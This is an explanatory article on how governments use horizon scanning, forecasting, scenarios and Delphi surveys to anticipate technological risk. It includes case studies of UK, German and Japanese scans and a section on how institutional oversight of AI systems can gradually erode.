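# Horizon-scanning methods used by public bodies to anticipate technological risk

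## What horizon scanning is, and what erosion of AI oversight means

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of threats, opportunities and emerging issues. Governments use it to learn about technological risks while there is still time to act, and several have permanent scanning units. Scanners read trade journals, research papers and foreign newspapers, among other sources, for weak signals, which are early, ambiguous signs of a change whose importance is not yet clear. In *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*, the Government Office for Science points British civil servants to a definition from Sir Jon Day's 2013 review of horizon scanning. Under that definition, a scan looks beyond the current parliamentary term, and its results feed into policy.

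Such units could watch for the risk that people and institutions gradually lose the ability to see what artificial intelligence (AI) systems do, judge it, and correct or stop it.

### Scanning, forecasting, scenarios and assessment

Foresight is the organised use of methods such as horizon scanning, expert surveys and scenarios to inform decisions about the future. In Britain, "Foresight" is also the Government Office for Science's name for its long series of projects on large, cross-cutting issues.

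The methods are easiest to tell apart when applied to the same example, such as software that reads welfare claims and drafts a decision for an official to sign.

A horizon scanner looks for developments around this software that the ministry has not noticed, and records them in short notes. A note might describe a pilot in a foreign town, a supplier hiring benefits lawyers, or a complaint on a claimants' message board. None of these proves much. In *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the Government Office for Science defines weak signals as early warning signs "intuitively thought to be significant", which leaves much to the scanner's judgement.

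A forecaster estimates the probability of a defined event, for example that by the end of 2030 at least ten British councils will be sending out decisions that no official has read. In January 2031, anyone can check the estimate against what happened.

A scenario writer describes different futures in which the software might be used. The usual method starts from two critical uncertainties, meaning factors that are both important and hard to predict. Here they might be whether claimants trust the software and whether outsiders can inspect its reasoning. Combining the two possible answers to each question gives four futures, and the writer turns each into an internally consistent account of life in, say, 2040, usually without assigning it a probability. Officials can then test a policy against all four, for example by asking whether a rule that a human must sign every decision would still protect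 claimants in each.

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects and the policy options for dealing with them. An assessor would ask how often the software errs, which claimants bear the errors and what an appeal costs, then set out the options, from licensing suppliers to an outright ban. Any of these exercises can draw on a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and then answer again.

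The Government Office for Science distinguishes sharply between futures work and forecasting. It argues that forecasting models extend past trends using a fixed view of how the system works, so they become less reliable over the long run as the system changes. This is a fair criticism of statistical models, but it applies less well to people who forecast by judgement, one question at a time, since they can estimate the probability of a break in the trend.

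Three main kinds of public body use these methods. One kind advises the executive, meaning ministers and officials. For example, the UK's Government Office for Science advises the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It also runs a technology horizon scanning service for civil servants, according to its page *Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies*.

Offices that advise a legislature give elected members analysis that does not come from the ministries those members scrutinise. The best-known example is the US Office of Technology Assessment, which served Congress from the 1970s until Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

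Defence units look decades ahead at rivals, wars and weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence, for instance, publishes *Global Strategic Trends*, one edition of which covers the period to 2055. Defence units sometimes use net assessment, a long-range comparison of rivals' strengths and weaknesses.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, gave both the standard reason for looking early at a technology's risks and the standard reason to doubt that looking early can work. Genus and Stirling quote his 1980 formulation in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. In a technology's early stages, when people can still control it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are plain, control has become "costly and slow".

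Collingridge's own example was the car. In 1908 changing its design and use would have been easy, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Today everyone can see the harm, but changing the car means also changing the many things that depend on it. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, calls these two situations the "prediction horn" and the "control horn" of the dilemma.

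Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless at the early stage, and favored decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and cheaply and undo at little expense. He also advised keeping several technical options open, so that society does not come to rely on any one of them.

If he was right, horizon scanning has little to offer, but Croy raises an objection that seems hard to answer. Correctability costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some estimate of how bad the mistakes will be. A planner who could not foresee smog in 1908 could not have worked out the cost of monitoring for it either. Predictability also varies. The consequences of the electric car were far easier to foresee in 1990 than those of the petrol car were in 1908. To be worth doing, scanning only has to provide some useful knowledge earlier, while the technology is still cheap to change.

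The strict form of the dilemma is also inconsistent with the historical record. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, treats the dilemma as a tension between knowledge and control whose strength varies from case to case. Regulators have done well where a new technology produced a familiar kind of hazard, such as pollutants whose chemistry was already known. They have also done well with nuclear power and civil aviation. Nobody could calculate the odds of a rare accident with much confidence, but engineers could build in several layers of protection, and competent organisations ran the systems.

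The article finds that risks are harder to manage when the cause of harm is newly identified, when the risk depends on how people and politics respond to an innovation, and when the technology is a diffuse, loosely defined capability. AI fits at least the last two descriptions. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the dilemma may be more apparent in AI than anywhere else, because the risks are hard to forecast until companies have deployed the systems at scale.

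Collingridge's work also bears on AI oversight because his remedy assumes that somebody can see a mistake and has the power to undo it. If that ability erodes, a society loses its fallback for when foresight fails.

### How to judge a warning

Weather forecasters have worked out much of the vocabulary for this, because they find out every day whether they were right. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of specialists in checking weather forecasts, gives an invented year of daily rain forecasts as an illustration:

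| | It rained | It stayed dry |
|---|---|---|
| Rain forecast | 82 hits | 38 false alarms |
| No rain forecast | 23 misses | 222 correct negatives |

The forecasters caught 82 of the 105 rainy days (78%). Of their 120 rain forecasts, 38 (32%) were false alarms. Overall they were right on 83% of days, but someone who always forecast dry weather would be right on 71% of days and never catch any rain. Overall accuracy overstates forecasting skill more when the event is rarer, and technological disasters are rare.

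Forecasters can also raise their hit rate by warning more often, so the hit rate means little unless false alarms are counted too. Horizon scans are prone to this problem because scanners are usually advised to include doubtful items, and a long enough list will contain some hits regardless of its compilers' skill. An evaluator who reads only the list will not see what the scan missed.

Where forecasters give probabilities, a further test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and what happens. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% occur. (Meteorologists call this "reliability".) A common overall measure of error is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

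Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability given, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Rare events again make it easy to look good. If something happens one time in a hundred, always forecasting zero gives an average score of 0.01. Forecasters should therefore be compared with someone who knows only the base rate. This takes many forecasts, because a single probability other than 0 or 100% proves almost nothing either way.

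Lead time is the time available to act between a warning and the event. The US National Weather Service's verification rules list it separately from whether warnings match events. How much is enough depends on the remedy. A few minutes may be enough for a family to reach a cellar, but as Ojanen and colleagues point out, laws can take several years to enact. If only a new law could prevent a harm, a warning six months ahead would count as correct but be nearly useless.

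That leaves the effect on decisions, which can be unrelated to accuracy. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is almost always right but helps nobody. A forecast that puts thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots scores badly on accuracy, yet may be very useful to whoever has to warn the public. Where failing to forecast an event would have serious consequences, as with fog at an airport, it can be sensible to warn too often on purpose.

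Even an accurate and timely warning has to reach somebody who can use it. The National Intelligence University (2024), which trains US intelligence staff, counts this as a separate function, in which analysts must communicate warnings persuasively to decision-makers with the authority to act. Analysts also have to overcome a lopsided incentive against acting. According to The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, a policymaker who acts on a warning that turns out wrong visibly loses political capital or gains a reputation for crying wolf.

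The influence of futures work is also hard to prove. The Government Office for Science concedes that it will be difficult to show afterwards that such work led to a better idea or prevented a bad one.

### Heeded warnings and scenarios without probabilities

Warnings from horizon scans are harder to score than weather forecasts because governments can act on a warning and prevent what it predicts, whereas a forecast doesn't change whether it rains. Suppose a scan warns that a flaw in the benefits software will cut off thousands of people by mistake, and the ministry fixes it in time. A table like the one above would count the warning as a false alarm, even though it led the ministry to prevent the harm. Epidemiologists face the same problem when a grim projection leads people to stay at home, the epidemic shrinks, and critics question whether the alarm was justified.

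A warning should count as a false alarm only if the event did not happen and would not have happened even without action. Nobody can observe the second condition directly. An evaluator can check whether the danger was already building before anyone acted, or look at a similar place that ignored the warning, but neither settles the matter. The definition also gives bad forecasters an excuse, since they can claim that a failed warning prevented the event. Anyone who claims this should be able to name the action taken and explain how it prevented the harm. A good warning is easiest to prove when people ignore it and disaster follows, so collections of famous warnings probably contain too many ignored ones.

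Scenarios raise a different difficulty because they come without probabilities, so the Brier formula can't score them. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) describe scenario planners as holding that so many futures are possible that one can speak only of their plausibility, while forecasters believe they can calculate odds. If a unit publishes four very different futures and one of them roughly comes about, the other three don't count as errors and the match is only a partial success. A close match also means less when the four futures cover a wider range.

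Scenarios have another purpose. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) quotes the futurist Herman Kahn, who said that they supply "ersatz experience" of situations with no past parallel. An evaluator can still check whether the scenarios included the factors that turned out to matter, whether events stayed within the range they covered, and whether any official changed a plan because of them.

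Parts of a scenario can also be scored. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman propose breaking each scenario down into the forces behind it and the signals that would accompany them, then turning those signals into questions with definite answers. Forecasters assign probabilities to the possible answers, and the actual answers show over time which assumptions are holding up. The scores assess the scenario only as far as the questions capture it.

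### AI oversight and four ways it can erode

AI oversight is the ability of people and institutions to see what AI systems do, judge it, and correct or stop it. Those who exercise it include engineers who test systems before release, officials who sign AI-drafted decisions, regulators, courts, legislators and journalists. Erosion of oversight is a gradual loss of that ability, often while the formal rules stay in place. For example, a ministry may lose much of its oversight if it keeps every form but nobody reads them. A legislature that scraps a useless form does not erode oversight, because the change leaves people just as able to check and correct AI systems.

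AI systems can become harder to monitor or test. For example, a firm's expenses software might give a written reason for each refusal, until a faster and more accurate version replaces it and returns only "approved" or "refused". The firm's auditor would still have the right to inspect every decision, but would no longer have any reasoning to check.

Human reviewers can approve work without really checking it. The benefits official from the earlier example now receives 300 drafts a day. The drafts are nearly always right, so the official signs each one after a glance. Every letter still carries a human signature, as the rules require.

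Public bodies can lose access, expertise or independence. For example, a city transport department might have only one engineer who understands the software that runs the traffic lights. If that engineer leaves to work for the supplier and the department does not fill the post, the department then relies on the supplier's own annual safety report.

Laws can be too weak, too late or out of date. For example, a country might require shops to tell customers when they are typing to a chatbot. Retailers lobby for exemptions, and parliament postpones the start date twice. By the time the law applies, most customers are talking to an AI voice on the telephone, which the law does not mention. Legal scholars call this last failure, where technology changes faster than legislation, the "pacing problem". Better drafting solves only part of the problem. The 29 European specialists whom Ojanen and colleagues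 surveyed in 2024 broadly agreed that whether AI rules stay useful will depend more on putting them into practice and enforcing them than on their technical details or scope.

The four forms can reinforce one another. A regulator without engineers will not notice that reviewers have stopped reading, and a legislature that hears of no problems has little reason to update the law. *Design sketches*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the related point that gradual disempowerment (the slow loss of human influence over events) is very difficult to notice and stop without good awareness of where things are heading.

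The tests for warnings also suit a slow loss of oversight less well than they suit a storm, which arrives on a particular day. Oversight may fade over ten years without any distinct event to predict, in which case lead time has no end point. A forecaster can be scored on such a decline only if somebody first sets a measure, a threshold and a date. For example, the forecaster could be asked whether the benefits official's median time per case will fall below thirty seconds by the end of 2028.

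## How governments scan, and what surveys of practice show

The Government Office for Science's Futures Toolkit gives British officials a five-step scanning method that people with little or no experience can follow. The steps are to recruit a group of scanners, identify sources, gather and store their findings, analyse them, and write up the results. Someone has to settle the scope first, and a careful team would review the scan some years later.

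An invented example shows what can happen to a signal during scanning. A union newsletter in a small foreign town briefly reports that managers at the local benefits office have just set officials a target of sixty signatures an hour. The officials sign decisions drafted by software.

### One signal, from scope to review

The people involved in a project first agree on a scoping question, before anyone starts reading. The Government Office for Science suggests looking ten or twenty years ahead, or more. It uses transport to show why the wording matters. A team that asks about the future of the car is likely to miss changes it would catch by asking about the future of mobility. Suppose a British ministry asks which AI tools benefits offices will use by 2040. The newsletter item would be off the subject, because the town has bought nothing new. It would be relevant if the ministry asked who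 will check benefit decisions in 2040, and how.

The ministry then recruits its scanners. The office suggests starting with no more than ten, from a range of backgrounds, and two or three people to organise them. They list places to look, such as professional journals, newspapers from around the world, blogs, social media, and web searches that pair the subject with "2040". The office encourages them to include sources in languages other than English. Even so, they are unlikely to choose a foreign union's newsletter unless one of the scanners used to work in a benefits office.

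Each scanner writes roughly a page a week on what a development is, how it relates to the policy area and why it seems important. Ten scanners produce sixty of these notes in six weeks. The Government Office for Science's *Horizon Scanning* (2024) offers a template that departments can adapt, and the Toolkit lists the details to record. A note on the newsletter item might read:

| Detail | Entry |
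|---|---|
| Date and author | 14 May, a former benefits official |
| Source | Link to the newsletter, with a translation |
| What it is about | Officials must sign sixty AI-drafted decisions an hour |
| Link to our policy | Our own safeguard is also an official's signature |
| Why it seems important | Nobody can read a claimant's file in a minute |
| PESTLE category | Legal (or social?) |
| Timescale | Now in one town, perhaps five years elsewhere |
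| Importance | Medium |

PESTLE is a checklist of political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental changes. The office tells project teams to count the notes under each heading to check whether the scan leans too heavily on one of them, such as technology.

Next the team looks for patterns. It can sort the notes by PESTLE heading, but the office thinks it is often more interesting to look for themes in the notes themselves. On its own, the newsletter item is a complaint about workload. But other scanners might have written about a court that accepted a signature as proof of human review, and about a supplier whose software no longer gives written reasons. Sorting by PESTLE heading would separate these notes, which together suggest that human review is turning into a formality.

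At a workshop, the scanners then place each development on a grid, scoring its likelihood and its impact from 1 to 5. Likely developments with a high impact are "vital for planning", while the team can set aside unlikely ones with a low impact. The workshop might give the review theme a 2 for likelihood, since the evidence comes from only three places, and a 4 for impact. The office rates that combination a medium to low risk, though it still wants the report to cover such cases. But the report has room for perhaps four to eight drivers of change, so the team could easily leave the theme out. The workshop also doesn't have to attach a measure or a date to the 2, so nobody can check later how accurate it was.

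The write-up should say how new each driver is to the organisation and whether current policy already allows for it. Officials can then use the results in other exercises, such as stress-testing. The office urges teams to plan in advance how they will use the findings, and to involve decision-makers early instead of presenting them with a finished report. For its own technology work, the Government Office for Science is developing GOSInsights, a web application that gives civil servants access to its data and analysis. Defra, the environment department, used the Toolkit's scanning tool in a 2024–25 project by the contractor Andthen, according to *Weak signals and trend analysis* (2025). In *Radar 2026*, Defra's lead horizon scanner, Murdoch (2026), calls the department's radar of emerging technologies useful only "when it leads to real change". In the invented case, real change could be as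 modest as the ministry starting to record how long its officials spend on each decision.

The Toolkit's five steps do not include checking how earlier scans turned out. The office suggests that teams with a continuous scan use each workshop to refocus it and report new developments in issues they have raised before, which keeps the scan current but does not test it. Reviewers of the invented scan would check after about three years whether the town kept its target, whether other towns copied it and whether the ministry acted. They would need the rejected notes as well as the report, to see what the workshop wrongly dropped.

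### Four ways to gather signals, and their biases

*Debiasing with foresight*, by Erdmann and Kimpeler of the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI, provides useful terms for describing what scanners miss. Erdmann and Kimpeler ran a three-year project for Germany's Federal Environment Agency on how digitalisation is changing environmental research and government. They use three "filters" that the management scholar Igor Ansoff described in 1975. The surveillance filter is the limited set of places an organisation has the resources to watch. The mentality filter is people's habit of judging new things by past experience. The power filter is the effect of hierarchy on whose signals count. The paper also lists three biases of judgement: confirming one's own assumptions, preferring positive trends and overestimating how predictable the future is.

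Manual scanning is most obviously limited by the surveillance filter, because a group of ten can read only so much. Its strength is that a person with the right background can see why an odd item matters. Erdmann and Kimpeler tried to broaden their scan by choosing a team with expertise ranging from semiotics to data science, reading "fringe" sources such as podcasts and community platforms, and interviewing unconventional thinkers. They also gave weight to contributions from juniors and newcomers, whose views the power filter tends to exclude.

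The Government Office for Science suggests a Delphi survey of experts as a short cut, ideally with 12 to 16 people, though the Food Standards Agency invited 300 to one on the British food system. In the office's version, each expert first offers about ten ideas. The organisers merge similar ones and send the list back, and each expert picks the ten most important. In a final round, the experts rank roughly the top 40%. Anonymity should weaken the power filter, but the office warns that a narrow panel risks groupthink. Voting also works against early signals, since only one expert may have noticed them and such ideas rarely win. The office seems aware of this, since it tells analysts not to limit themselves to the highest-scoring ideas.

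A team in a hurry can do a "scan of scans", reading what other scanners have published. The office considers this good input but "inevitably" out of date. A scan of scans also repeats the original scanners' blind spots. If five scans all picked up an idea from the same think-tank report, it can look as though five teams found it independently.

Erdmann and Kimpeler used text mining to look for themes in digitalisation that their team had no time to find by hand. They scraped online articles into two collections, one of general news from outlets such as the BBC and one of science news from journals such as *Nature*, and applied topic modelling, a statistical technique that groups documents by the words they share. Topic modelling rarely produced a meaningful picture of the field. Nearly every document online uses some digital vocabulary, so the team struggled to tell signal from noise. Searches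 that paired digitalisation with a narrower subject, such as artificial intelligence, did turn up useful single articles, but the team found it more efficient to use other sources and to run targeted web searches with new terms from the best articles. They note that semi-automated scanning had worked in biotechnology, presumably because that field has a more distinctive vocabulary.

The German project offers only weak evidence on whether software finds signals that people miss. It was one team's experience, and Erdmann and Kimpeler don't report how many signals each method found or how many software alone found. Topic modelling is also much cruder than current language models, which can read each article and judge whether it bears on a question, so the result probably understates what software can do now. Language models don't solve the problem of coverage, though. One would find the union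 newsletter only if the newsletter were online and somebody had thought to ask about workloads as well as AI. Teams scanning for developments in AI may also run into the German team's vocabulary problem as more documents mention AI.

A fair test would give people and software the same question and the same months of material, and ask judges to rate both lists without knowing the source of each signal. The ratings would still need checking against events some years later. Opinion surveys can't replace this test. The World Economic Forum's *What AI’s role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025) draws on a survey of foresight practitioners that it ran with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It reports that confidence in using AI is lower in the public sector than in industry, but that finding doesn't show how many signals people or software miss.

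For now, public bodies tend to keep people involved in scanning. The German parliament's technology assessment office, TAB, has had a partner institute scan regularly since 2014, according to TAB's *Horizon scanning*. Software does the first search and analysis, and experts then validate and evaluate the results. AI has a similar but smaller role in the British Toolkit, where it gathers basic information that human scanners can then organise.

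### What the surveys count

The OECD's working paper *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) is the largest of three recent surveys. It covers 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, by bodies ranging from government units to international initiatives, with diverse practices. The OECD identifies advanced materials, quantum technologies and bioengineering as key technologies. It also reports that scanners have trouble interpreting early signals and calls for robust standards.

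The OECD paper draws partly on a smaller collection, Fraunhofer ISI's *Scan of scans*, so the two surveys are not independent. *Scan of scans* gathered and synthesised 64 technology scans from the same years. It included only openly available scans, which leaves out those that defence ministries classify and those that other departments keep private. There is no reason to think that these hidden scans resemble the public ones.

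The third survey covers method in more detail, but in a much narrower area. In *A scoping review of horizon scanning approaches*, O'Connor, Eastaugh and colleagues (2025) asked whether anyone had used horizon scanning to identify new research methods. Most of the team work at the Innovation Observatory, a national scanning centre funded by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR). They searched in June 2024 without limits on date or field, screened 727 records and read 47 in full. Five studies fully qualified and another 13 qualified in part. The five were all from environmental, ecological and earth science, on subjects such as fossils, rivers and marine animals.

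The reviewers compared the five studies with a seven-stage framework from EuroScan, an international network that tracks new medicines and medical devices. The stages are detecting signals, filtering them, setting priorities, assessing likely impact, sharing the results, updating them and evaluating the process. All five described how they detected signals, usually through a literature review. None clearly reported how it filtered them, and only two gave criteria for setting priorities. None formally assessed impact or mentioned a plan to update or evaluate its findings.

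None of the five papers reports a self-evaluation. This doesn't give a rate for governments, because these are academic papers, whose teams have less reason to plan an update than a permanent unit has and may have evaluated their work without saying so in print. The OECD's summary of the 129 exercises gives no figure for how many teams checked their past results. Even a team that completed EuroScan's last stage might not have checked whether its warnings came true, because "evaluation" there means improving the process, for example by searching more efficiently.

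### Seventy-one products and one surprise

The Office for Product Safety and Standards, Britain's product regulator, documented its first scan, *Horizon Scan 1.0* (2024), in unusual detail. Its staff and the foresight team at Arup, an engineering firm, drew up a long list of technologies, sorted it into a taxonomy, chose scoring measures, wrote a rapid evidence review of each technology, and then scored and ranked all 71. Panels of product experts and technology specialists checked the scores.

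Each technology could score up to 25 points across five measures: relevance to the regulator's duties, scale, harms, wider impact and benefits, and closeness to market. The internet of things (everyday objects that connect to the internet) ranked first with 22.0. Machine learning ranked fifth with 20.5, and AI seventh with 20.3. Jetpacks and human implants tied for the highest harm score.

The team allowed for different priorities by multiplying each measure's score by

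n × w / Σw

where n is the number of measures, w is the weight of the measure in question and Σw is the sum of all the weights. Doubling the weight of harm and leaving the other four at 1 gives harm a multiplier of 5 × 2 / 6, or about 1.67, and each of the others 0.83. The regulator chose this weighting for its own use of the results, but the ranking it published is unweighted. The team also tested how much the weights mattered. Raising any one of them by 10% moved a technology by only about half a place on average. That is reassuring about small changes in the weights, but it is no check on the judgements behind the scores.

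The scoring favours technologies that are already on the market, which is odd for a horizon scan. A technology earns the full 5 points for closeness to market if it is already widely available, and only 1 if it is still in the laboratory. Another sub-score rewards a large existing market. This makes sense for a regulator deciding what to work on next, but it pushes weak signals down the list. Plastics and polymers ranked 13th and heat pumps 19th, though both are already familiar.

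The scan was also slow. The researchers collected their evidence in January and February 2023, and the regulator published the results in November 2024. By then, as it acknowledges, consumer AI systems had improved significantly, and the government had published a white paper on AI and hosted an international summit. The regulator had already set up a separate AI workstream. The ranking seems to have followed events at least as much as it anticipated them.

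The Government Office for Science defines "technology surprise" as a disruptive and unexpected development in science or technology, which may come from a breakthrough, a new use or rapid adoption of something that already exists, or several technologies converging. *Scanning the horizon for the next technology surprise* (2025), a guest article by the office's staff for the technology trade body techUK, says that the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 can reasonably count as one. The staff describe the signals since then about AI and robotics as "numerous and clear", but by that time the importance of AI was widely apparent. They do not cite a warning from before the release, and they accept that something may still happen that nobody could have predicted.

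The article gives more detail on how the office follows up promising signals. It carries out rapid technology assessments, which bring together evidence and expert opinion for departments. For AI in robotics, staff consulted more than 40 experts and analysed publications, patents and private investment to separate hype from sound engineering and learn what might keep Britain from benefiting. They concluded that AI could make robots much more capable, but that the models still made strange errors and the benefits would depend on industry adopting the machines.

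### Do technology lists overlook institutions?

The Government Office for Science organises its scanning around a taxonomy. Over 150 experts helped to build it, and it sorts more than 350 technologies into eight families (*Helping government to understand the technologies of the future*, 2025). Officials had been using different words for the same things, and a shared list lets them compare findings. Scanning keeps the list up to date. But a list of technologies has no natural place for a signing target in a benefits office, because the software there has not changed.

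The omission is clearer in the product-safety scan, because the regulator recorded what it removed. It took "automation" off the long list because it considered it a driver of change rather than a specific technology, and it moved broad trends to a separate chapter. It scored harm by the severity of possible injuries and by counting hazards of ten kinds, such as fire, sharp edges and toxic chemicals. The hazard closest to a failure of oversight is "lack of protection", such as a smoke alarm that does not go off. Reviewers could comment on harm to privacy or finances, but their comments did not affect the harm score.

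The regulator's team also considered measuring "readiness to regulate" but left it for later discussion because the question was so complex. The measure would have covered political will, existing legislation, the regulator's knowledge, the costs of regulating and access to testing facilities. A fall in almost any of these would mean a loss of oversight, so this measure would have been the most useful part of the scan for monitoring institutions.

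The regulator did pay some attention to institutions. According to the trade journal of the Chartered Trading Standards Institute, CTSI (2025), the regulator's report also identifies online marketplaces and fast-changing supply chains as areas where regulation will need to keep pace. But the regulator treats these changes as background, and they cannot come first in a ranking that covers only technologies.

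Erdmann and Kimpeler set up their scan differently, starting with the environment agency's work and asking how digital change might affect it. They looked for changes in the technology itself, direct effects on research and policymaking, and indirect effects through the rest of society. Their 20 search areas included the stages of making, carrying out and evaluating policy, as well as education and private life. The newsletter item would have fitted easily under carrying out policy. The team found about 70 weak signals, and workshops with 45 outside experts helped condense them into ten future topics and eight cross-cutting issues. This approach made the field very wide, which is partly why the automated search returned so much noise. The two researchers say that the agency's use of the results still needs evaluation.

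A government that prefers to organise its scans by technology could get some of the same benefit with less effort. For each technology on its list, it could record who is supposed to check the systems in use, how many people do so and how long they spend, then review the answers every year.

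## Scans, expert surveys and tournaments scored against events

Few scanning teams check how their old lists turned out. One exception is the global scan of conservation issues that William Sutherland, a conservation scientist at Cambridge, has organised every year since 2009. Staff from public bodies such as England's Environment Agency take part.

### A conservation scan ten years later

The idea came from conservationists' experience with biofuels. In 2006 President George Bush announced a programme to introduce them, and the European Union followed with similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the environmental costs, which became apparent only much later. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019) write in *Conservation issues on the horizon* that their community was unprepared for a problem it could perhaps have foreseen if anyone had been looking.

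The first scan listed fifteen topics that were novel, little known and potentially important for biodiversity. A decade later, in *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) reviewed what had happened to each topic, traced how often scientific papers and news stories mentioned it, and scored the change in its importance. Five topics, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors to collect environmental data, had become prominent and had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had a small effect, and three had not emerged.

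Whether this is a good record depends on how the six moderate cases are counted. The five clear successes alone give a hit rate of 33%, and adding the moderate cases raises it to 73%. Sutherland and Ockendon go further, writing that "almost all" the issues have increased in importance, with exceptions such as changes in denitrifying bacteria. These summaries are compatible, because a topic can become more important without having much effect, but they give very different impressions of the scan.

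The scan identified issues early. In a 2010 survey of conservation organisations, 77% of respondents had not heard of microplastics as an issue, and 54% had not heard of synthetic meat. The evidence that the scan affected decisions is weaker. By 2018 the organisations knew more about most of the topics and were doing more about them, but newspapers were also covering microplastics widely by then, which could also explain the change on that topic.

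Sutherland led both the scan and the review, and the review covers only the topics that made the final list. Scientists publish more papers every year, which means many topics that were obscure in 2009 will have gained mentions by 2019 whether or not anyone picked them. A better test would compare the fifteen chosen topics with those the group considered and rejected. If half the rejected topics also became prominent, the hit rate overstates the group's skill. The reviewers also did not search for important developments that the scan had missed, even though the scan was started because of a missed development.

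The group has kept its procedure simple and cheap, with a budget of £9,000 a year at the time of the review. Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues describe the current version in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*. Twenty-six participants consulted about 700 people and submitted 96 issues. After removing some and merging others, they privately scored the remaining 88 from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and potential impact. They discussed 35 at a workshop, scored them again and published the 15 with the highest median ranks. Participants receive the list in different orders, so that tired scorers don't all neglect the same items.

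Each year the group also reviews some of its issues from ten years earlier, and one from 2016 shows how hard it is to score a warning that somebody may have heeded. The group warned that melting sea ice could open the central Arctic Ocean to unregulated fishing. In 2021 an international agreement banning such fishing for at least sixteen years came into force. A simple tally would count the warning as a false alarm, though the danger may have been real and the agreement may have removed it. Sutherland and colleagues accept that nobody can determine whether appearing in a scan affected what happened to an issue.

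The 2016 list also included artificial superintelligence, and the group now reports that this issue has developed rapidly. AI in general has, but the developments the group discusses are mostly tools that identify species or process images and sound, which are far from superintelligence. Later developments are easy to match to a vague heading. Sutherland and Ockendon seem aware of this problem, since they say that the most successful issues are often specific ones, such as lionfish invading the Atlantic.

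### Asking the public whether scenarios came true

Washida and Yahata (2020), in *Predictive value of horizon scanning for future scenarios*, instead used ordinary people's opinions to measure the accuracy of scenarios. In May 2019 they showed 262 people in Japan twenty short scenarios that various groups had written between 2006 and 2014, and asked how far each had become reality.

| Who wrote the scenarios | Method | Number | Average share who judged them accurate |
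|---|---|---|---|
| Japan Science and Technology Agency, 2006 | Horizon scanning | 8 | 40.3% |
| NEDO, a Japanese technology agency, 2007 | Technology roadmap | 3 | 24.9% |
| Business students, 2012 | Horizon scanning | 6 | 42.7% |
| Deloitte, 2014 | Other methods | 3 | 30.8% |

A sensible argument for asking the public is that what usually matters to society is how many people use a product, whereas most checks of technology forecasts test whether it exists. In 1991 a Japanese government agency forecast that the country's market for personal mobile communications would be worth about $2 billion in 2000 if there were a breakthrough. It was worth about $10 billion by 1999. The forecast was too low by a factor of five, but an evaluator who checked only whether mobile phones had gone on sale would have counted it as correct.

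The comparison between methods is unfair. The roadmap scenarios described Japan around 2025, six years after the survey, and one of them had robots building towers a thousand metres high. A scanning scenario for 2019 said that incomes would become more unequal and that people would stop thinking of themselves as middle class, which respondents could easily agree with if they felt pessimistic. The researchers also set aside four of the five roadmap pamphlets as too futuristic to compare, then chose three scenarios from the fifth. They were not neutral, since Washida had helped to write up the 2006 scenarios and works at the university whose students wrote the 2012 set. The gap of roughly 10 to 18 percentage points may be due as much to the choice of scenarios as to horizon scanning. On average, fewer than half of respondents thought even the scanning scenarios were accurate.

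The paper also describes eight signals that one of the two researchers presented in November 2014. Four concerned infected mosquitoes, syphilis, tuberculosis in Japanese slums, and prostitution and drugs in Europe, and the other four concerned China's growing power. None concerned a new respiratory virus, and at the time he regarded disease and China as independent matters. Washida and Yahata nevertheless argue that he clearly foresaw the COVID-19 pandemic and China's part in it. Their claim is a cautionary example of hindsight, because eight signals this broad were bound to fit something that happened over the next five years.

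### How a Delphi survey reaches its answer

Delphi surveys are easier to check because the experts usually have to give a year. For example, a ministry might ask experts when most British councils will use software to draft benefit decisions.

| Expert | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2031 |
| B | 2030 | 2031 |
| C | 2031 | 2032 |
| D | 2033 | 2033 |
| E | 2036 | 2035 |
| F | 2040 | 2036 |
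| G | 2050 | 2050 |

After the first round, the organisers tell everyone that the median answer is 2033 and that, leaving out the earliest and latest answers, the range is 2030 to 2040. The experts don't learn who gave which answer. Most then move their answers towards the middle, but G, who thinks that councils cannot afford the software, doesn't change the original answer. The range shrinks from ten years to five (2031 to 2036), while the median remains 2033.

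The result looks more certain than before, even though the experts have learned only one another's views and have no new information about councils. If most councils are using the software by 2028, expert A will have abandoned a correct answer.

*Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes a similar case in Japan. In a national survey published in 1997, experts predicted that scientists would be able to clone livestock from ordinary body cells by 2015. They answered just before researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997. Yokoo, who worked at the government institute that runs the surveys, treats this as a typical weakness of the method. A median forecast can hide the few experts who see a breakthrough coming.

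### Japan's surveys, checked after twenty years

Japan has surveyed experts about the next thirty years of science and technology roughly every five years since 1971. The number of topics grew from 644 in the first survey to 1,149 in the fifth, published in 1992. Since then, the organisers have periodically asked experts to judge which of the old topics have come about. Yokoo describes Japan as the only country with an unbroken series of such surveys, so it is an unusually good test of how expert surveys perform over decades.

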